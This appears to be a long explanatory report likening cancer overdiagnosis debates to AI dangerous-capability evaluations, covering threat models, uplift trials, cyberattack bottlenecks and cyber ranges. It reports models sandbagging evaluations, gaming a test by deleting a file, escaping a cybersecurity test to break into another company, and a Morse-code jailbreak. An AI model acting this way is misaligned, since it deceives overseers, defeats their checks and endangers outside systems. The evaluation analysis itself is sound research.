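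Within two years, doctors had diagnosed invasive cancer in the same breast in 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitoring group. This result met the trial's standard for showing that monitoring was not appreciably worse. The lower rate does not mean that monitoring prevents cancer, because surgeons who remove DCIS sometimes find an invasive tumour that the biopsy needle missed. That tumour is immediately counted in the surgery group's rate, but in a monitored woman it could go unnoticed for years.

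Many women also did not follow their assignment. Only 264 of the 473 women assigned to surgery (56%) had an operation for DCIS, and 82 of the 484 assigned to monitoring (17%) had one too. This made the groups more alike and a difference harder to detect. Median follow-up was about three years, which is short for a disease that can take a decade or more to become invasive. COMET is good evidence that a woman can safely take time to decide about surgery, but weaker evidence that she will never need it.

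### Whether Grade Group 1 should be called cancer

Some doctors argue that Grade Group 1 prostate tumours should no longer be called cancer, since nearly all of them should be monitored rather than treated. UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate 'cancer' still be called cancer?* reports that up to 40% of American men with Grade Group 1 still have treatment, which can damage urinary, bowel and sexual function. Some also lose access to life insurance because of the diagnosis. Suggested replacement names include "precancerous" and "prostatic neoplasm of low malignant potential", the term proposed in *Rethinking Gleason 6 Prostate Cancer* (Kovac, Weiss and Arap, 2025). Pathologists have already made a similar change for a type of kidney tumour that has never been known to spread.

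Fifty experts met to discuss the question, heard 36 commissioned presentations and came to no final conclusion, according to NEJM Clinician. The *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* reported on the meeting in 2025. Pathologists are mostly against the change. In the Genitourinary Pathology Society's survey, 82% of the 196 respondents opposed it, according to CAP Today.

Opponents of renaming worry most about higher-grade cancer that the biopsy missed. The study of 117,162 men with Grade Group 1 shows that a low biopsy grade can accompany other signs of high risk. Rajal Shah, the society's president, would accept a non-cancer name when a pathologist has examined the entire prostate, but not for a biopsy. Ming Zhou, who debated him in CAP Today, agrees that a biopsy leaves the tumour's behaviour uncertain. To convey this, he would call the finding a "prostatic neoplasm" and add a note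 that it might still be an aggressive cancer and needs further tests.

AUANews' *Editorial comment* supports the objection with figures from the ProtecT trial. Of the men who died of prostate cancer, 46% had been in Grade Group 1 at diagnosis, as had 51% of those who developed metastases. But about 77% of all the men in the trial started in Grade Group 1. Grade Group 1 on a biopsy is not harmless, but it carries a much lower risk of death than the higher groups, with roughly 21 deaths among 1,270 men (1.7%) compared with 24 among 380 (6%).

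Estimates of that risk also vary with the length of follow-up and the grading rules. AUANews cites a long-term mortality of 13% among Swedish men with Grade Group 1 on surveillance, while Zhou estimates 15-year mortality at 1% to 2% regardless of treatment.

The biology is disputed too. *Dr. Catalona's opinion on the debate about renaming Gleason grade group 1* notes that many Grade Group 1 tumours share high-risk genetic changes with higher-grade cancers. AUANews' *Removing the cancer label from Gleason 6* replies that some lesions pathologists do not call cancer also have such changes, and nobody proposes to rename those.

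The other main objection is that men who are told they don't have cancer may stop attending follow-up. Supporters reply that people with colon polyps return for repeated colonoscopies without a cancer diagnosis, and AUANews' *Grade group 1 should be followed as a neoplasm not a cancer* calls the fear "theoretical, not empirical". Wolinsky, who campaigns for the new name, cites a survey in *'Threading the Clinical Needle' on Gleason 6/GG1* of more than 450 men on surveillance, only 5% of whom said they would quit if the label changed. These men had already accepted surveillance after being told they had cancer, so they may be more committed than future patients who are never told that.

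### The 2026 estimate of lives saved

Vickers et al. tried to weigh these effects against each other in *Prostate Cancer Mortality After Relabeling Low-Grade Prostate Cancer as Precancerous* (*JAMA Oncology*, May 2026). Their model starts from about 100,000 American men diagnosed with Grade Group 1 each year. In the main scenario, the new name causes 452 extra deaths a year because some men abandon surveillance. It prevents 2,835 because more men accept PSA screening, which finds other, more dangerous cancers early enough to treat. The net result is 2,383 fewer deaths a year.

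All of the lives saved in this calculation come from extra screening. Without it, the same model would predict 452 more deaths a year. If deaths prevented rise in proportion to the increase in screening, the new name would have to produce at least 16% of the assumed increase to offset those deaths (452/2,835).

The assumption is that fear of overdiagnosis and overtreatment keeps men away from screening, and that a milder name would bring them in. Baranwal (2026) reports in *Redefining Grade Group 1 Prostate Disease May Reduce Prostate Cancer Deaths* that the researchers also tested less favourable assumptions. They raised progression during surveillance by 50%, doubled the share of men who abandon surveillance and allowed only a limited increase in screening, which Cancer Health gives as 10%. In the model, there were still almost 500 fewer deaths a year.

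Reports disagree about the smallest increase in screening that would still save lives. Baranwal and Cancer Health describe it as a 3-point rise in the screening rate, while UCLA Health describes it as enough extra screening to reduce metastatic prostate cancer by 3%. That reduction could well require a rise in screening much larger than 3 points.

For a change of name to prevent 2,835 deaths a year, about 1.3 million more men would have to start screening every year, assuming the European screening trial's rate of one death averted for every 456 men invited. The true number could be lower, because some of the invited men in the trial never had the test and some of the control group did, but it would still be large. The full benefit would take two decades to arrive.

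Nobody has measured whether it would. In experiments where people chose between hypothetical diagnoses, they preferred a non-cancer label and were more likely to choose surveillance under it. Catalona objects that such choices are oversimplified and depend on how researchers present the options. The experiments also cover only what a man does after a diagnosis, not the earlier behavior that the 2,835 deaths depend on. Matthew Cooperberg, one of the model's authors, described it to Wolinsky as "a thought experiment", though a valuable one.

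According to Baranwal, the researchers argue that critics must now show either that a new name would barely affect screening or that its harms would outweigh the lives saved. But the evidence that men would accept more screening is no more direct than the evidence that they would abandon surveillance. The model also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the extra biopsies and false positives from more screening, and the treatment that men in Grade Group 1 might avoid.

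The model has nevertheless changed some minds. Peter Carroll, a pioneer of surveillance who had long resisted renaming, became one of its authors. He told Wolinsky that the word "precancerous" won him over because it implies that patients need follow-up but not treatment. Otis Brawley, a prominent critic of prostate screening, endorsed the renaming in an accompanying editorial.

Doctors can also reduce overtreatment without renaming the disease. Shah says that in some European countries, 95% to 100% of men with Grade Group 1 accept surveillance, even though doctors there still call it cancer.

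## What would an indolent finding be in an AI evaluation?

An indolent finding in an AI evaluation would be a worrying capability that a model really has, but that would not lead to severe harm even if the developer released the model without extra restrictions. Correctly detecting such a capability would be overdiagnosis. In a false positive, the model only seems to have the capability, perhaps because it memorised the test's answers from its training data.

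| Medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Lesion | Capability |
| Progression to symptoms or death | Completion of a harm pathway |
| Patient | Deployment setting, including the model's users, likely attackers and society's defences |
| Treatment | Safeguards, or a decision not to release the model |
| Overtreatment | The cost of restrictions that prevent no harm, such as refusals of legitimate scientific questions |

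The comparison in the table is original. AI researchers do not appear to use "indolent" or "overdiagnosis" for test results, but they do distinguish between a capability and the harm it might cause. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. They say that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are most useful for showing that a capability exists, not for showing how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

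Some researchers have made narrower comparisons with medicine. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* compares evaluations to in vitro studies, the laboratory experiments that precede human drug trials. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) borrows the idea of a surrogate endpoint. Neither comparison implies that most detected capabilities are indolent, and nobody has the data to estimate what share are.

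### Four ways a real capability can be harmless

Suppose the criminal group that wants to extort money from a hospital gets into the network in 80% of its attempts, then reaches the machines with the records 50% of the time, escapes notice 5% of the time, and locks both the files and the backups 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 1.6%.

**The capability may not affect the bottleneck.** A model that got the group into the network every time would raise the group's chance of completing an attack only to 2%, because the group was already good at that step. If a model instead raised the group's chance of escaping notice from 5% to 50%, the chance of completing an attack would rise to 16%.

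**Existing tools may already supply the same capability.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI models add to what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also defines its capability thresholds relative to existing tools. The result of such a comparison depends on what counts as an existing tool. If last year's AI models count, five new models in a row could each add 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success and look almost harmless, even though together they added 25.

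**The actor may be unable to complete a later step.** A model might coach someone through growing a dangerous virus, but that person may be unable to use it in an attack.

**Defences may prevent the harm.** If a model is good at finding software flaws, the hospital can use it to find and fix its own flaws before attackers reach them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) therefore says that a threat model must consider how access to an AI system changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Because that change is so hard to work out, the paper recommends using the capability level as a stand-in for risk. This is practical, but it treats a capability as equally dangerous whether or not anyone could do harm with it.

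These conditions often reduce the risk without removing it. Even the model that only helped the group get into the network would lead to four more completed attacks per 1,000 attempts.

### Righetti's argument and his proposed trial

Luca Righetti argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

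His main example is biology. The UK's AI Safety Institute found that models did about as well on advanced questions as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up. This did not show that the models could teach a layperson to make a weapon, because laboratory work also involves adapting written procedures to the equipment at hand. On a test of fixing faulty procedures, models did much worse than PhD-level researchers. Even if a later model passed that test, a layperson might not know what to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to follow its advice.

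Righetti therefore suggests starting from a test that would convince sceptics and working backwards. His hypothetical "gold standard" is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors, and the other half could only use the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory equipped like one in a garage, plus a large payment if they succeeded. They would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the practical skills. For safety, they could work on a defective virus, and a trusted team could carry out the most dangerous steps.

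Righetti does not set a threshold, but asks whether a success rate of 5% would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%. When a reader asked what it would mean if both groups did well, he replied that this would be bad news, but that AI would not be making the difference, so safeguards on models would probably not reduce the risk.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* doubted that practical skill is much of a barrier, because many people have worked in a laboratory and an attacker could pay one of them to teach the basics under a pretext. If the commenter is right, a trial in which novices must learn everything alone could make a capability look more harmless than it is.

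A 2025 laboratory trial that Righetti helped to run is the closest anyone has come to his proposal. In that trial, AI did not significantly raise novices' success across the core tasks combined.

### The cost of waiting for better proof

If policymakers insist on proof of this kind, they may not have it when a dangerous model arrives. Righetti himself warned that models could match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action.

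Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releases. Once models score well, developers have to show that their safeguards would stop a dangerous model from doing harm. Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to test that.

In a post for METR (2026), Righetti writes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the scores can no longer rule out danger on their own. Large trials are too slow to replace the benchmarks for every release. Four new frontier models came out while his own trial was running.

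SecureBio argues that missing a real biological danger would do far more harm than raising a false alarm, and that critics of evaluations rarely account for the harm of waiting for stronger evidence. Under the threshold rule from decision curve analysis, if missing a dangerous capability is 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. Waiting for a trial to prove the danger would set a much higher threshold. But the rule requires a believable probability of danger, which capability tests do not provide.

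The dispute is also about who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors do. Inconclusive tests therefore hold a model back only if the burden is on developers.

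As a compromise, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. SecureBio also hopes to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. Vaccine researchers similarly use immune measurements to predict protection. Righetti adds that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because safeguards can take months to develop.

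### No record of untreated cases

Doctors learned how often low-grade prostate cancer kills by following men who had no curative treatment, some for more than 20 years. AI evaluators have no such cohort. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that researchers want to predict have not happened. Waiting for them would defeat the purpose of predicting them. Even in cybersecurity, where real attacks are common, the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI contributed.

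Researchers can make up for some of this by testing whole pathways in simulation and by checking how much a risk estimate depends on guesswork. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusions hold. Two risk models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most. That agreement makes a ranking more credible, but it is little evidence of calibration, which researchers can check only against outcomes.

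### Capabilities that grow after the test

A tumour can progress after a biopsy, so doctors repeat the biopsy during active surveillance. An AI model can become more capable even if its developer never changes it, because users find better ways to prompt it and build better tools around it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can show the least a model can do, but not the most.

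This weakens Righetti's claim that a model that fails a test is probably safe. SecureBio accepts the claim only for tests with thorough elicitation, which developers don't always do. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticizes developers for not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing new bioweapons.

To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators need to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would attempt, although it calls the right amount an open question. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions of the model that lack safety training, which attackers should not have access to. That advantage could be enough against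 amateurs, but a government with its own experts might still find more than the evaluators did. Developers would also have to repeat the tests as tools improve.

### Attackers with a choice, and models with millions of users

Unlike a tumour, an attacker can look for the easiest way to cause harm, so evaluators have to consider every pathway a capability could support before calling it harmless. If a capability supports ten independent pathways and each has a 2% chance of being open to an attacker, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

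The list of pathways also changes. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to separate chatbots, which could help novices, from specialised biological models, which could help experts design worse pathogens. AI agents that write software blur this division because they could help people modify or build the specialised models.

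However, different pathways often share steps. For example, several ways of making a pathogen may require the same controlled material, so a strong defence at that step would block them all. Evaluators can then concentrate on the shared steps, but they still have to look for ways around them.

A tumour also threatens only one patient, but an AI model can serve millions of users. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful help in one of every 100,000 risky conversations. Ten million such conversations would produce about 100 harmful answers, but a test with 520 prompts would have a 99.5% chance of producing none. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released.

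Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, has calculated how much evidence a clean result provides. If evaluators want to know whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, a run of 458 prompts without a harmful answer reduces the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of ten. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts reduces those odds by only 23%.

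Kaur proposes using more discriminating tests rather than longer ones. If an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts do in the 0.1% case. These rates are illustrative. To measure the real ones, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous or safe.

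### Releases that nobody can undo

Active surveillance is reasonable because doctors can still treat the tumour if it changes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model after release. Righetti limits his plan for twice-yearly trials to releases of this kind where a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove its refusals with a little further training. Whether a tumour is indolent depends partly on how long the patient has left to live, but a published model can remain in use indefinitely. An attacker might complete a pathway years later with tools that did not exist when the evaluators tested the model.

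A developer can still watch and wait before publishing a model's weights. It could first offer the model only through its own servers, look for attempts at misuse and release the weights later if it found little cause for concern. Governments and companies could use the delay to strengthen their defences. They can keep doing so after publication, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

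### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may hide an ability, much as patients sometimes feign an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of a capability during an evaluation. It cites experiments in which frontier models selectively underperformed when told to, and others in which some models did so as part of their own scheme. SecureBio warns that a developer might also suppress its model's scores on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability continued to grow.

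Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect feigned impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests, so someone who scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so this method could easily miss deliberate underperformance.

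Evaluators have other ways to uncover hidden ability. In some experiments, researchers recovered it by adding random noise to the model. Evaluators can also train the model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep its score low. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of software flaw, but not for superhuman abilities, because nobody has examples to train on. SecureBio says the problem "hasn't yet been conclusively solved".

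Sandbagging makes a low score less reassuring but does not cast the same doubt on a high one, because a model cannot complete a task beyond its ability unless it cheats or has memorised the answers. If a model may have recognised the test, Righetti's rule that failure suggests safety holds only as far as evaluators can show that the model was really trying.

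## How is a threat model turned into a test?

A threat model describes a whole attack, but a test has to measure something specific. Evaluators therefore choose one or more steps of the attack to test, find out how well the attacker would do without the AI model, and specify in advance which result would change their decision.

### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker, Segal and colleagues at the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) recommend starting with the decision a test will inform, because it rules out many possible tests (*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, 2025). In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with the coming year and with sites in one state. If the state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs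 to test for attacks on them.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| What is the harm? | Damage to infrastructure in the state, for example through wiped servers |
| Who is the actor? | A software developer who works at the site |
| What does the actor already have? | Programming skill, some knowledge of the site and a place inside its network |
| Which ability is missing? | Moving from one machine to others while still able to run malicious code |
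| Which result would change the decision? | The system's code spreads and does damage in 10% of attempts, against the security products that such sites use |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to begin with the most severe outcomes, using past attacks such as the 2017 NotPetya malware as a guide. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also recommends writing down each scenario's attacker, the flaws exploited, the steps and the estimated damage, and revising the scenario as attackers change their methods.

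The bottleneck depends on the actor. An outsider would first have to study the site and break into its network, but the developer in the example is already inside, so the official would learn little from testing those skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that may explain uranium enrichment to anyone, though the explanation is of little use to someone without centrifuges. The actor can also be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

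The example from Gekker and colleagues has no measured baseline. A result of 10% would hardly matter if developers at the site could already do this damage in 9% of attempts with existing tools, but it would be a hundredfold increase if they could do it in only 0.1%.

Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test. If they wait for the results, the argument over what counts as dangerous may come just before the developer releases the model.

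### How a test can measure the wrong thing

Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract the flag from a file. It wrote a command and the command's expected output, including the flag, without opening the file. The challenge had evidently been in its training data. In another test, a system had to reproduce the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score.

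Some challenges have little to do with attacks. One popular competition includes a maze-solving puzzle, which tests general computer science. Other tests underestimate the danger because evaluators cut off internet access for safety, while a real attacker could look things up.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also mislead, because a model that completes 90% of a task and fails at the end scores zero. That is reasonable if the threat is a model acting alone. But if the threat is a person using the model, that person might finish the task, so evaluators should also score its parts separately. Gekker and colleagues add that a test set should contain several similar tasks, so that one lucky or unlucky result does not determine the conclusion.

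### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways to establish that a model's risk is acceptably low.

| Assessment | What evaluators do | Reassuring result | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model with an earlier one, mostly on benchmarks | It is less capable than a model already judged safe, or similar to one whose safeguards it will share | Days |
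| Bottleneck | Test an ability that experts think attackers lack | The model cannot supply the ability | A few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer |
| Threat simulation | Have people or the model attempt a large part of the pathway | The model adds little or nothing to their success | Too expensive to repeat for every model |

Developers usually start with the assessment that takes the least work, which is comparing the new model with one already in safe use. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can stop there. If not, they test it on the bottlenecks, and if it gets past every one they can identify, they simulate the threat or add safeguards as a precaution. They may also run the assessments in parallel, or use an early simulation to check whether they have chosen the right bottlenecks.

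A relative capability assessment assumes that the earlier model was actually safe and that general benchmark scores track dangerous abilities. The second assumption becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold. A model could score about the same as its predecessor overall and still be much better at one dangerous task.

Bottleneck assessments depend on experts choosing the right bottleneck. A model might fail at devising new biological threats and still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. Evaluators may judge whether a bottleneck remains by checking whether a novice using the model still performs well below an expert. This assumes that only near-expert performance is dangerous.

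Evaluators also tend to test one model at a time. An attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details, and get past a bottleneck that neither model could get past alone. New tools can also make this possible months after the test. The Forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin or giving each result an expiry date.

A threat simulation can be run without guessing the bottleneck, but it can overestimate or underestimate the risk. A laboratory study can make an attack look easier than it is, because the organisers give volunteers a clear goal, a workspace and materials, which real attackers would have to arrange for themselves. But a small study may miss a real effect, and a slightly different scenario might have gone better for the attacker.

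### Google DeepMind's cyberattack framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, show how one developer built a bottleneck assessment. They began with records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, such as researching a target's infrastructure or writing more persuasive fraudulent emails. The records came from Google's threat intelligence group and included the use of Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The records show what attackers wanted from AI, but not how often it helped them, and they leave out attackers Google never noticed.

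From these records and databases of past incidents, the researchers chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving access
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
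- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what resources it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry, Stuxnet and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the days of labour and other expenses for each of seven phases, assuming that a typical Google security specialist would do the work without AI. The researchers counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

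| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run them | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
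| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. The last phase's share falls to 11% without SolarWinds, an unusually expensive case.

If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1/0.64). Free installation would save only 3%. But most attacks could fail at a cheap phase, so the most expensive phases are not necessarily the ones that most limit an attacker's chance of success. The experts also had a Google specialist in mind, and a novice would probably struggle with different phases.

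Pattern Labs supplied 50 unpublished challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. Rodriguez and colleagues gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got the syntax of a command wrong, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed.

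The model did best at operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), with a success rate of 40%, compared with 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting flaws. Each figure comes from only a few challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues say that evasion matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together make up only about 10% of the average cost. By their measure, the model's best skill would save attackers little money. That skill could still matter a great deal if detection is what usually stops them.

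Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion soon became outdated. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* reported that, on a benchmark based on the same framework, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from end to end. The first version could no longer show that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

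### Multiplying the steps

Costs show where attackers spend their effort. To estimate how often they succeed, evaluators need the probability of passing each step. For a pathway with five steps, the chance of completing it is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Each *p* is a conditional probability, the chance of passing that step given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

Suppose a skilled group attacks the hospital described earlier. The group has a 5% chance of escaping notice, but a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the other four steps.

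| What the AI model changes | Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9⁴ × 0.05 | 3.3% |
| Makes one strong step certain | 0.9³ × 0.05 | 3.6% |
| Makes all four strong steps certain | 1 × 0.05 | 5% |
| Raises the weak step to 50% | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | 33% |

Improving a step multiplies the group's overall chance of success by that step's new probability divided by its old one. Here that factor is 1/0.9 for a strong step and ten for the weak one. A model could therefore get perfect scores on tests of the four strong steps and still add less than two percentage points to the group's chance of success.

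The result also depends on how many times the group can try. If each attempt has a 3.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. A model that only made attacks cheap enough for the group to afford 20 attempts instead of one would help it more than a model that raised the chance of success in a single attempt to 33%. Gains in speed and scale can therefore be dangerous even without a breakthrough in skill.

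### Where the simple product fails

The formula is exact only with conditional probabilities, which evaluators rarely have because they usually test each step separately, from a fresh start. A model that takes over an administrator's account in such a test may do worse in a real attack if the break-in has already alerted the defenders.

Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all hospitals have weak security, and a group passes each of the five steps there 90% of the time. The other half have strong security, and the group passes each step there 10% of the time. Tests across all the hospitals would give an average of 50% per step, and multiplying the five averages gives an estimated 3% chance of completing an attack. But the group completes 59% of its attacks on hospitals with weak security and almost none on the others. Its overall success rate is therefore 30%, nearly ten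 times the estimate.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can also overestimate the overall success rate. For example, half of attackers might use a noisy method that gets them in 90% of the time but escapes notice only 10% of the time, while the other half use a quiet method with those rates reversed. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so the product is 25%, but either method gets past both steps only 9% of the time.

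Repeated attempts may not be independent either. If 3.3% of hospitals have a flaw that lets the group in every time and the group can never get into the rest, 20 attempts on one randomly chosen hospital still have only a 3.3% chance of success. Attacks on 20 randomly chosen hospitals would have a 49% chance of at least one success.

The attacker may also find a way around the weak step. For example, the group might be able to bribe an employee to switch off the monitoring, with an independent 30% chance of success. Its chance of getting past that step would then be 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or 33.5%, and its chance of completing the attack would rise from 3.3% to 22% without any help from AI. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with evasion would not prevent the bribery.

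Human help can have a similar effect. A model that passes each of four steps 90% of the time but always fails the fifth will score zero when tested alone on the whole attack. If the group hires a specialist who passes the fifth step half the time, the pair will succeed in about 33% of attempts.

### Testing people with and without the model

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should measure what people can do with a model, not only what the model can do. They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model.

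Their main measure is the uplift ratio, *U*, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They also define a synergy ratio, *S*, which divides the performance of people with the model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. If people succeed 10% of the time on their own, the model 40% and the two together 35%, *U* is 3.5 but *S* is only 0.875. The model makes these people much more successful, but it succeeds more often when it works alone.

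A ratio of two risks is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show how many percentage points the risk has changed by. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% is a ratio of 5 but adds only 0.4 percentage points, while an increase from 20% to 60% is a ratio of 3 and adds 40 points. Evaluators should report both the ratio and the change in percentage points.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small study, having no successes in the comparison group could easily be luck. If the true success rate without AI is 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight people in a comparison group will fail.

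Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, and about 470 in each to detect a rise from 1% to 5%.

Past studies have been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations, several of which give no sample size. An OpenAI study of biological research tasks had 25 people in each condition and found a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. An Anthropic study had only eight per condition. Researchers often used graded scores instead of pass or fail, which reduces the number of people needed, but groups this small can still miss a large effect.

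A statistically non-significant result does not show that a model is safe, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits that researchers set beforehand. They would also relax the usual corrections for multiple comparisons, because these can hide real risks, but doing so makes false alarms more likely. If researchers measured 20 unrelated outcomes without any correction, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model had no effect.

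Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they use a harmless substitute, or proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their worked example, which uses made-up numbers, a proxy has an 88% probability of being a valid substitute. Researchers cannot fully check a proxy when the real task is too dangerous to run.

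Vaccaro and colleagues, like Righetti, would rely on benchmarks between trials. They suggest using past studies to fit a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. The nine evaluations they list used different tasks and scoring, so researchers would need many more comparable studies to fit such a formula.

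## What have end-to-end cyberattack tests shown?

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test something close to a complete harm pathway, because they can build a network, let a model attack it and then delete it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has built several of these networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model completed an entire attack on one of them for the first time. By December, two newer models were succeeding in every attempt on a much better defended network.

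### Single skills and whole attacks

AISI also gives models 95 capture-the-flag challenges, each testing a specific skill, such as working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. The hardest of the four levels, expert, is meant for people with ten or more years of experience. No model could solve an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of 73% at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

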